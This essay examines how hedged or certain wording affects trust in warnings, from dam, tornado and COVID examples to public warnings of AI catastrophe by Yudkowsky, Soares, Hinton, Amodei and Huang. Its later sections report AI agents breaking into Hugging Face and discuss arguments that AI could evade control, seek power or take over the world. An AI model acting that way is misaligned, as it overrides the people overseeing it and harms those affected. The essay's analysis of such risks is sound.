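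Hedging may shrink a speaker's audience even when it doesn't reduce their trust in her. Researchers who analysed more than two million Twitter messages about scientific findings found that users shared the more uncertain ones less often. They found the same pattern in an experiment with messages written by a language model. A scientist who follows the advice above could keep her readers' trust and still have fewer readers than a colleague who leaves out the range.

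### Do experts gain by sounding unsure?

Hedging might be safer for people whose expertise nobody questions, and Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) argued that it helps them. In their three experiments, non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, and experts when they expressed doubt. Karmarkar and Tormala attributed this to incongruity. Listeners don't expect a hesitant expert or a confident amateur, so the mismatch draws their attention.

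Another team later repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. This was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before anyone knew the results. The expert did better by sounding certain (*d* = 0.28, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52). The effect for the non-expert could easily have been chance (*d* = 0.10, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.34).

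These figures don't show that experts gain more from certainty than amateurs do, because the intervals overlap heavily and the direct test found no difference between the groups. But even the lowest plausible value for experts is above zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they gain by expressing doubt. When the researchers also controlled for the reason the reviewer gave for being sure or unsure, certainty had an overall effect of 0.25.

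A restaurant reviewer who isn't sure about a restaurant is doubting her own opinion, which is closer to saying "I am not sure, but" than "There is a 57% chance". The replication therefore fits well with what Gaertig and Simmons found. Even experts seem to be penalized for sounding unsure of themselves.

The effect of hedging on trust may depend more on who is listening. Palmeira and Heath measured how reflective participants were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself was highly certain. High scorers would presumably accept an engineer being 99% sure that a sound dam will survive a dry week, but they might well object if she were equally sure that a cracked dam would survive a winter of storms.

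Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers who make several predictions seem more expert if their confidence varies. Suppose one engineer says she is 85% sure about each of four dams, while another gives 60%, 95%, 70% and 75%. The second is less confident on average but may come across as the better judge. This inference is sensible because dams differ, and someone who gives them all the same figure may not have looked closely at any of them. But a fraud could also vary her numbers. Even people who notice variation may not use it well. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments with moving dots, participants responded too little when an adviser was surer than usual.

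### When a hedged forecast seems to fail

Now suppose the engineer tells the council that the dam has a 70% chance of holding, and it bursts. Many people would say she was wrong. They would be right if they meant only that the outcome she thought more likely didn't happen. But the burst can't establish that 70% was the wrong figure. If she is calibrated, three in ten of the dams she gives this figure will fail, and this may be one of them.

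The outcome is still weak evidence about her. In the earlier example, one wrong claim made at 95% confidence cut the chance that an engineer was calibrated rather than a bluffer from 80% to 29%. A wrong claim at 70% confidence cuts it only to 71%, because a calibrated engineer makes that mistake 30% of the time and a bluffer 50%. She would have to be wrong three times in a row at 70% confidence before the councillor should think she was probably a bluffer.

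A longer record can count heavily against her. If she gives ten independent forecasts at 70% and no more than three come true, something is almost certainly wrong, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in 100. The council can check her forecasts for other dams, since it can't rerun the winter ten times.

The form of a forecast affects how harshly listeners react when it seems wrong. People typically take "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 20%, so events described that way should happen about one time in five, but listeners don't usually allow for this. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) studied how people judged a communicator who had called an event unlikely, in words, numbers or a mixture of the two, when the event then happened. They consistently found that the apparent mistake damaged her credibility least when she had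 given only numbers. It made no difference whether she gave a single figure or a range.

Jenkins and Harris (2018) propose an explanation based on which outcome a phrase draws attention to. "It is unlikely that the water will reach the school" makes people think of a dry school, while "There is a 20% chance that the water will reach the school" makes them think of a flooded one. If the school floods, the first speaker seems to have predicted the wrong outcome, although both gave roughly the same forecast.

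This explanation also suggests that a number will give the engineer less protection. "Likely to hold" and "a 70% chance of holding" both make people think of a dam that holds, so both should look wrong if it bursts. Jenkins and Harris report that the advantage of numbers over words is inconsistent for high probabilities. She could instead say there is a 30% chance the dam will burst. That should look better if it does burst, but if it holds, people may remember her for frightening them needlessly.

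People may also blame her because they heard advice as well as a forecast. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, a follow-up to this work, found that words such as "likely" conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than numbers did, but conveyed the probability less clearly. A councillor who hears that the dam will "likely hold" may conclude that nobody needs to leave the valley. But a 30% chance that the dam will burst is a very good reason to move people out, even though it will probably hold.

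The follow-up recommends that experts separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for forecasts and well-reasoned arguments for advice. The engineer could say that the dam has a 70% chance of holding, and that the families below it should leave before the rain starts because they could die if it fails. If the dam then holds, the council can still ask whether the evacuation was worth the trouble, but it has no reason to treat her forecast as a false alarm.

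## What do failed public warnings do to trust in those who gave them?

When a public warning fails, the people who gave it usually lose some trust, and they tend to lose more if they sounded certain. It is less clear that the public then ignores the next warning.

A warning can fail by being a false alarm or by understating a real danger, and the second failure usually does far more harm. Suppose moving the families below a dam elsewhere for the winter costs £100,000, and the council values the harm from a flood that catches them at home at £10 million. Moving them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a burst that winter is above 1%. An engineer who recommends moving families below every dam with a 10% chance of bursting gives good advice, even though about nine in ten of her warnings will be false alarms.

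Those false alarms show that she was overconfident only if she gave a probability above 10%. But the families had to leave home whatever figure she gave, and they may be less willing to go next time. Researchers call this reluctance the false-alarm effect, or the cry-wolf effect.

### Tornado warnings

On average, 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). If false alarms make people complacent, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are more common.

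In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this by comparing American casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. The effect appeared whichever areas and periods they used to calculate the ratio.

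Forecasters could issue fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would then miss more tornadoes and give people less time to shelter. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally, so forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one for the other. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that he saw merit in reducing false alarms (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). By the 2009 estimate, that helps only if forecasters don't give up too much warning.

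Better forecasting avoids the trade-off. The national false-alarm ratio fell between 1986 and 2004, and Simmons and Sutter credit the fall with reducing deaths by 4 to 11%. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) reports that, over the same years, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about rose from 25% to 75%, and the average notice rose from about five minutes to 13.

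However, casualty figures don't measure trust. Someone may ignore a siren because she doubts the forecasters, or because she trusts them but has come to think tornadoes rarely hit her street. LeClerc cites evidence that people judge an event less likely after living through many occasions when it could have happened than after only reading the odds. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed, such as how sturdy the houses are.

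Lim and colleagues later found no sign of the effect in four surveys with 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are, and their guesses about the local false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one.

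People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who take warnings seriously are also more likely to notice and remember the ones that turn out to be false.

If residents don't know how often local warnings are false, it is hard to see how that rate could change their trust, unless it affects them in ways they can't report. But the surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour and covered one region at a later time. Simmons and Sutter's figures show what happened to people, but not why. A cry-wolf effect on tornado casualties is therefore plausible, but the two studies don't establish it.

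### Adding a probability

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment that directly varied the number of false alarms. Over a series of simulated nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Each night, participants saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Some groups received more false alarms (advice to salt on nights that stayed above freezing) than others. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing.

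InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment with 354 participants that found a moderate cry-wolf effect. Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly made no reliable difference to how often they followed the advice. Adding a probability to the warnings led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

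The probability may have helped by protecting trust. A participant who saw only "salt the roads" might feel misled by a mild morning, while one who also saw "30% chance of freezing" would know that a mild morning was likely. But the probability also let participants tell a marginal night from a dangerous one, so their better decisions alone don't show how much of the benefit came from trust.

People can ignore a warning even when officials sound certain. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in September 2008, officials warned residents that they faced "certain death" if they stayed. LeClerc reports that 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders did not comply. We can't tell how many would have stayed if the officials had given a probability instead. But everyone who stayed and survived knew firsthand that the warning was false as stated, whereas one person's survival would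 not have disproved a warning that "one in five of you will die".

### Frightening projections in a pandemic

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments relied on epidemiological models, which project how a disease will spread under stated assumptions. In May and June 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 American adults to test how the way these models were presented affected support for them. Cornell University, where both taught, summarized the results in *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020).

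At least in the short term, alarming messages about the worst projections and the consequences of inaction raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science. Messages that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive, as Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*. A range of projections also won less support than a single figure, according to HealthExec.

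That seems to conflict with the experiments in which giving a numerical range reduced trust in a speaker only slightly or not at all. But support for using a model is closer to a measure of influence than of credibility. Kreps says leaders can acknowledge the uncertainty in models without undermining confidence in science, so a hedge may leave people's trust intact but persuade fewer of them to support a policy.

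Kreps and Kriner also found that reversals in the projections were associated with lower trust in science. Kriner told Dolan that alarming messages can rally support in the short term but may do harm once new data contradict them. His inference is reasonable, but the surveys measured immediate reactions. To test it, researchers would have to show people a frightening projection, follow them until it failed, and compare them with people who had heard a cautious one.

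The source of a criticism mattered too. Support for using the models fell by 13% when participants read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it, and it even raised support among Democrats. Criticism from a disappointed ally may therefore do more harm to someone who gives a public warning than criticism from a known opponent.

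### A vaccine that works less well than promised

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) followed the same people before and after an imagined official statement proved wrong. In November 2020, before the public knew how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine on the news.

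Half of the participants read a confident announcement in which the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said that it would "significantly drive down the infection rate", allowing the government to lift restrictions. The other half read that the vaccine was "between 50% and 70% effective" and would "hopefully" bring infections down. In this version, the representative explained that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate and that there might be things nobody knew yet. All participants then imagined reading, a week later, that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective, according to the best research.

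The table gives the difference between the two groups in Cohen's *d*. In the last column, every difference favours the hedged announcement.

| | After the announcement | After the contrary news |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the representative | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Confidence in the representative | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| How effective people thought the vaccine was | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.01 | 0.20 |

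The confident announcement brought no advantage at the start. Trust in the representative then fell in both groups, but hedging made the loss smaller. By the end, the average person who read the hedged version trusted the representative more than about 63% of those who read the confident one. Intention to get vaccinated also dropped further after the confident announcement, but the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

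The hedged announcement was also wrong, since 40% was below its range. It missed by at least ten points, while the confident one missed by 20, so participants may simply have punished the larger error more. The confident representative had also promised more about infections and restrictions. Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once and can't say which part of the hedged wording helped.

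The participants started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, rating it at 2.13 out of 5. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people might take uncertainty as honesty in a politician but as incompetence in a doctor. They also cite an earlier experiment in which health officials said of a new vaccine that they were "not sure exactly how effective it will be". That wording lowered trust and willingness to be vaccinated from the outset, much as "I am not sure, but" hurt the sports advisers.

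Other research on changing evidence has had similar results. In an experiment on public health messages, Charlotte Dries and her colleagues found that acknowledging uncertainty limits the loss of trust when evidence changes, and that explaining the uncertainty does no apparent harm (Dries was interviewed about the experiment in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024). The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* suggests that it might also help if someone other than the speaker explains that early findings are often tentative.

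The vaccine announcement was reassuring, though, and the news that contradicted it was bad. When a warning turns out to be a false alarm, the news is good, so people may forgive the mistake more easily. A study of terrorism forecasts that Batteux and colleagues cite has the same limitation. Participants who learned that an attack had happened and saw the earlier forecasts blamed the forecasters less, and found them more credible, if the forecasts had expressed uncertainty. In both cases the outcome was worse than people had hoped, so the results are weaker evidence about how people judge someone who predicted a disaster that never came.

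People who lose trust in a speaker do not always lose trust in what the speaker was talking about. Batteux and colleagues cite their own earlier work on investment forecasts, in which people trusted forecasters less after they ignored uncertainty, but did not withdraw their money. With the vaccine, however, participants who trusted the representative less also tended to be less willing to get it.

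### Followers who are already committed

Most people who hear a public warning have little invested in it, but followers who have left jobs or quarrelled with their families because of it have much more to lose by admitting it was wrong. The best-known account of such followers is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the social scientists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, told a small group that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. Researchers and their hired observers joined the group under false pretences. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, the researchers' book about the group, the believers who had waited together kept believing when neither flood nor saucers arrived. The book reports that they concluded their faith had averted the flood and began to seek publicity and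 converts, which they had largely avoided before.

Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. The believers couldn't undo their sacrifices or deny that the flood hadn't come. Winning converts would ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it.

Thomas Kelly disputes the facts behind this explanation in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which uses newly unsealed archive papers. He says the group had been trying to win converts well before the date, and that after the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. He argues that the researchers knew their central claims were false.

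Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group they were studying. They fabricated psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events. Even if the believers had behaved as the book describes, we couldn't tell what they would have done without this interference.

*When Prophecy Fails* no longer gives us good reason to expect a failed forecast to strengthen followers' belief. Kelly's findings concern one small and unusual group, so they don't show that failed forecasts generally weaken belief either. The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on this case alone, since psychologists later tested it in many laboratory experiments.

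A movement can also look more committed after a failure without anyone's belief growing stronger. Suppose five followers are 90% sure of a prophecy and five are 50% sure, for an average of 70%. The prophecy fails, everyone's confidence drops by ten percentage points, and the five doubters leave. The average among those who remain is 80%. An observer who spoke only to them might conclude that the failure had strengthened the group's faith.

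### A disaster that can happen only once

Forecasters issue tornado warnings often and learn within hours whether each one was right, so a forecaster soon has a record that shows whether she is calibrated. Nobody can build a record like that for a disaster without precedent, such as an AI catastrophe.

One quiet winter is almost no evidence against an engineer who gave a low chance of disaster. Suppose an engineer says the dam has a 10% chance of bursting this winter, and the council thinks she is equally likely to be accurate or to be exaggerating a 1% risk. The dam would hold 90% of the time if she is accurate and 99% of the time if she is exaggerating. If it holds, the chance that she is accurate falls only from 50% to 48%. If she had said "It will burst this winter", the same outcome would have proved her wrong.

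Someone who predicts that everyone will die can't repair her reputation by being right, because no one will be left to give her credit. Her audience can only see the prediction fail or keep waiting. If she gives no date, it can't clearly fail, but listeners may still tire of it. The tornado and vaccine studies covered warnings and announcements that events soon tested, so we can't learn from them how trust changes over years of waiting.

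A warning can also fail because people heeded it. A tornado warning can't stop the tornado, but a council warned that its dam is about to burst can repair it, and a government that sees a frightening projection can impose a lockdown. If this prevents the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm. A speaker can guard against this by stating the condition in advance ("It will burst unless you repair the spillway"), although sceptics can still say the repair was unnecessary.

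One reason the cry-wolf effect might be weaker for an unprecedented disaster is that people may have to do less in response. Residents who shelter from a tornado and participants who salt a road spend time or money each time they respond, so false alarms make them less willing to do it again. Someone warned about a distant catastrophe may only have to support a law.

A failed warning could do more damage to belief in the danger itself when people have never seen anything like it. After a false alarm, people in Oklahoma still know that tornadoes exist because they have seen the wreckage. People warned of an unfamiliar disaster may have little reason to believe in it except the speaker's word, so if they lose trust in the speaker, they may stop believing in the danger too.

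## How certain do public warnings of AI catastrophe sound, and why?

Some public warnings of AI catastrophe are categorical, with no probability or caveat. In others, the speaker says only that AI "could" kill us, which is compatible with almost any probability. Speakers differ partly because some are surer than others, and partly because they disagree about how a warning should sound.

### The range of wording

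The best-known categorical warning is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky cofounded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI (2024) was just as blunt in its communications strategy, published on 29 May 2024. It wanted policymakers to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend.

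Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, expresses the risk in percentages. On 9 September 2026, a BBC interviewer asked him whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he replied, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, but it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

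Later that month he put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10 to 20% and called this a gut feeling (NDTV Profit, *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*). The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean he had become more worried, because catastrophic harm includes disasters that some people survive, and this time he gave no deadline.

Other speakers use "could" without a number, so listeners can't tell whether they have 2% or 80% in mind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him alongside Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. Bengio warned Canada's House of Commons in March about coming models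 that "could evade human control". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly called Coxon "correct", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hedges most explicitly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." By September, after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he stated that recommendation firmly ("We must slow the pace") but described the danger tentatively, as "my worry" that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. This is close to researchers' advice that experts keep forecasts and recommendations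 apart.

The same person can sound more or less certain from one week to the next. Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 16 September (Fourlis, 2026, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). He told reporters afterwards that AI "is going to get out of control unless we do something". Asked how long lawmakers had, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*.

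In early November, Geoffrey Hinton rejected the label "doomer" but warned of an AI "Chernobyl" this year or next, such as a temporary failure of financial or power systems. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* relays his interview from The Guardian. It uses "could" in its opening paragraph but "we will see" in a later heading, so he seems more certain to readers who get that far.

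Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, dismisses the danger and has given the most categorical number, a 0% chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030.

| Claim | Condition | Outcome | Deadline | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, book title, 2025 | Someone builds superhuman AI | Everyone dies | None | No reservation |
| Hinton to the BBC, September 2026 | None | AI kills all humans | A decade | About 10% |
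| Hinton after briefing Congress, September 2026 | We do nothing | AI gets out of control | None | No reservation |
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents grow more capable but stay as misaligned | A swarm takes over the internet | 6 to 12 months | "Could" |
| Huang, September 2026 | None | AI destroys the world | 2030 | 0% |

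### What the book's title claims

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if someone builds superhuman AI, which is different from predicting that everyone will die. A person can be nearly certain of their claim while being unsure whether anyone will build it. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of the claim and thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century. She should then put the chance of everyone dying that way at 57%. If governments banned the technology and she thought the chance of anyone building it had fallen to 10%, her figure would drop to 9.5%, even though she was still 95% sure of the claim.

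Soares expressed this kind of hope before the book came out, in his MIRI essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. If the book succeeds, he wrote, "maybe humanity will decide to do something else, and maybe we won't all die".

The condition also makes it misleading to compare the title with Hinton's 10%, which includes futures in which nobody builds superhuman AI in the next decade. Hinton might, for example, think there is a 50% chance that someone will build it by then, and that only superhuman AI could kill everyone. His 10% would then imply a 20% chance of extinction if someone does build it, which is still far from "everyone dies".

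Taken literally, the title covers any superhuman AI that anyone ever builds, but its authors believe something narrower, which IBTimes Australia summarises as a claim about labs that build superhuman AI with present methods. In a footnote to its strategy, MIRI says that never building such systems would be "tragic", and that it wants humanity to build them "once we know how to do so safely". The warning in the strategy is narrower still, covering only misaligned systems.

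The narrower claims require less confidence to defend. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, but only 50% sure that present methods would produce a misaligned one. She could present MIRI's sentence about misaligned systems to policymakers with little reservation. But assuming an aligned system would not kill everyone, she should be only about 48% sure that a superhuman AI built with present methods would. She would have to be nearly certain of both steps to assert the title without qualification.

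The "anyone" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes careful companies. If the title is right, a careful company that builds superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone just as surely as a reckless one, so it makes no sense to hope that the careful company builds it first. This is why MIRI wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. "Everyone dies" is also more extreme than many of the outcomes people fear, since the title would be wrong even if an AI catastrophe killed half of humanity.

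The title contains no date. MIRI writes in its strategy of acting "before it is too late" but doesn't name a year. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official who thought AI might start to wipe people out in as little as three years, but Soares does not endorse that figure. A claim without a deadline is hard to prove wrong, though people can check some related claims sooner.

The title also contains no probability. IBTimes Australia says that Yudkowsky "rejects a polite percentage". He and Soares are certain only that if superhuman AI is built, everyone will die. MIRI is openly unsure about other things, and thinks it "very likely" that it is making some mistakes or miscalculations in its own campaign. But someone who sees only the book's cover will not know about these doubts.

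IBTimes Australia gives three reasons behind the book's claim. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Once a system can rewrite itself, the goals that developers specified in training will no longer be the ones that matter. And because developers "grow" neural networks rather than design them, engineers can't inspect what a system plans to do.

By themselves, these reasons support "nobody could be sure it was safe" better than "everyone dies". An engineer who can't inspect the inside of a dam has good grounds for refusing to certify it, but not for announcing that it will burst. The title's conclusion also requires near certainty that the system's eventual goals would lead it to get rid of people, and that people couldn't stop it.

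### Why some speakers refuse to hedge

MIRI presents its bluntness as honesty: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." Grice's rule against claiming more than the evidence supports is usually a reason to hedge, but a hedge can also mislead. Suppose an engineer is 97% sure a dam will burst and tells the council there is "a real possibility" of it. Her statement is true, but the councillors will think she is much less worried than she is.

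This argument supports categorical wording only for speakers who are nearly certain. By the same reasoning, Hinton should say 10%. Soares likewise advises people to say "what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often", which someone who believes the risk is 10% can do without exaggerating. He adds that by cowardice he means leaving out content, not speaking in a modest tone, and concedes that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. If Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere but overconfident, listeners who believe them will still overestimate the danger.

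Soares also argues that diluted warnings arouse suspicion. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters, some of whom were his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares reasons that people who believed everyone was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the request looked "fishy".

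One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had required a little less. Soares acknowledges that the episode fits both views. His argument is also weaker against people who are less certain than he is. An engineer who is sure that a dam will burst but asks only for a yearly inspection seems insincere, but one who puts the risk at 1% may be sincere in asking for the same thing. Even a 10% chance of extinction would justify much more than paperwork, though, so his charge still partly applies to speakers in the middle of the range.

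Soares also claims that listeners will treat the belief that AI might kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the threat as obvious and serious if she does. This applies the confidence heuristic. He suggests that speakers also appeal to authority by asking sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. That is a fair answer to someone who calls the subject a fringe concern, but it doesn't support the book's title, since Hinton is one of those laureates and he puts the risk at 10%.

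MIRI also has a strategic reason to speak candidly. Many organisations already build coalitions and trade concessions, and MIRI says many of their staff agree with it in private but water the message down in public. Coxon similarly accuses AI executives of phrasing things "to sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear privately. Both accounts come from interested parties describing private conversations, so outsiders can't easily check them.

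The gap is a reason for one organisation to speak bluntly, but not for the whole movement to do so, because the gap would close if everyone spoke like MIRI. Soares goes further than the 2024 strategy. He calls cautious communication "useless at best" and thinks it has probably done harm, so he would like the gap to close.

MIRI words its warnings bluntly mainly because it wants drastic legislation. Legislators usually compromise, and MIRI expects them to weaken an ordinary safety bill until it no longer works. It thinks they will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that everyone will otherwise die, and that "nothing but the full unvarnished message" will make them understand this. MIRI accepts that people may ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects to keep its reputation for frankness.

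Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes from people who read the book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Readers with some loose personal connection to the authors also responded well.

On the other hand, few celebrities replied to their cold emails, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. Soares lists these gaps himself. His results show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt book, but nobody sent a comparable group a version that said "probably", and the endorsers were judging a whole book of arguments. Some may have been endorsing the importance of the subject more than the certainty of the title.

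### Amodei's case against certainty

Amodei shares many of MIRI's fears. In his January essay, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI smarter than any Nobel laureate. He says it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he disputes that it would inevitably choose to.

Amodei reconstructs the usual argument for catastrophe as follows. Developers train a system on many kinds of tasks. Gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the system learns to seek power in general, does so in the real world, and disempowers or destroys humanity in the process. He objects that people who consider this inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof.

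In particular, he thinks they assume that an AI pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat theories of AI behaviour turn out wrong.

This is a good reason to doubt that misalignment is certain, but a poor guide to how likely it is. Amodei is extrapolating too, because the models Anthropic has studied are weaker than the ones the book's title refers to. He also notes that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a dangerous tendency might not show up in tests.

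Amodei describes many ways in which a powerful system could turn on people. It might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else. If there were ten independent routes like these, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurred would be about 40%. So someone can reject the single story behind "everyone dies" and still arrive at a very high probability of catastrophe. Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, but neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles".

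Because of this uncertainty, Amodei favoured limited rules in January while people looked for evidence that might justify stronger ones. MIRI counters in its strategy that the capabilities it fears most can't really be demonstrated in advance, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". If so, waiting for proof is a mistake even for someone who is well calibrated. The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. The Hugging Face attack was a warning short of catastrophe, and it led Amodei to change his position, but a more capable system might not have given such a warning.

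Amodei also blames certainty for a political backlash. He writes that at the height of public worry in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using language reminiscent of religion and demanding extreme action that their evidence didn't justify. He may have been thinking of proposals such as Yudkowsky's, in Time magazine in 2023, to use air strikes to destroy data centres in countries that break limits on computing power. By Amodei's account, the issue became polarised, and by 2025 AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions.

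The order of events doesn't show that blunt warnings caused the change. AI companies were also growing fast, and American politicians were worried about China. The objections to regulation that Soares quotes are about such things, not apocalyptic language. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would set the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares takes these remarks as a sign that politicians had not understood the warning about extinction at all.

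In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of Amodei's essay. But he objected that Amodei, by calling the way some people think about AI risk "quasi-religious", was attacking those people and not their argument. He also thought the essay discouraged others from speaking plainly.

Amodei also calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who think nothing can help will not try. This criticism does not fit the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because they say that humanity can survive by not building it. It may better fit readers who remember only "Everyone Dies".

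By November he had stated the disagreement more clearly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The risks depend on how people build AI, he argues, and "with the right choices, we can make them very small". MIRI also believes that the outcome depends on a choice, but for now the choice it cares about is whether to build superhuman AI at all. Amodei thinks a careful developer can greatly reduce the danger, while "anyone" in the book's title implies that even a careful developer cannot.

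### The trouble with percentages

Amodei's point about dice also applies to Hinton's 10%. A single figure can hide how much the risk depends on what people do. Suppose companies have a one in four chance of racing carelessly, which would bring a 34% risk of extinction, and a three in four chance of being careful, which would bring a 2% risk. The overall risk is 10%, but a government that heard only this number would not learn that careful development cuts the risk by a factor of 17.

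Huang objects to the 10% figure. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's warning in October, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed, and that Nvidia profits from rapid development. Huang is right that no research has established the 10%, and Hinton himself calls it a gut feeling. But no research has established Huang's 0% either, and claiming 0% requires far more confidence.

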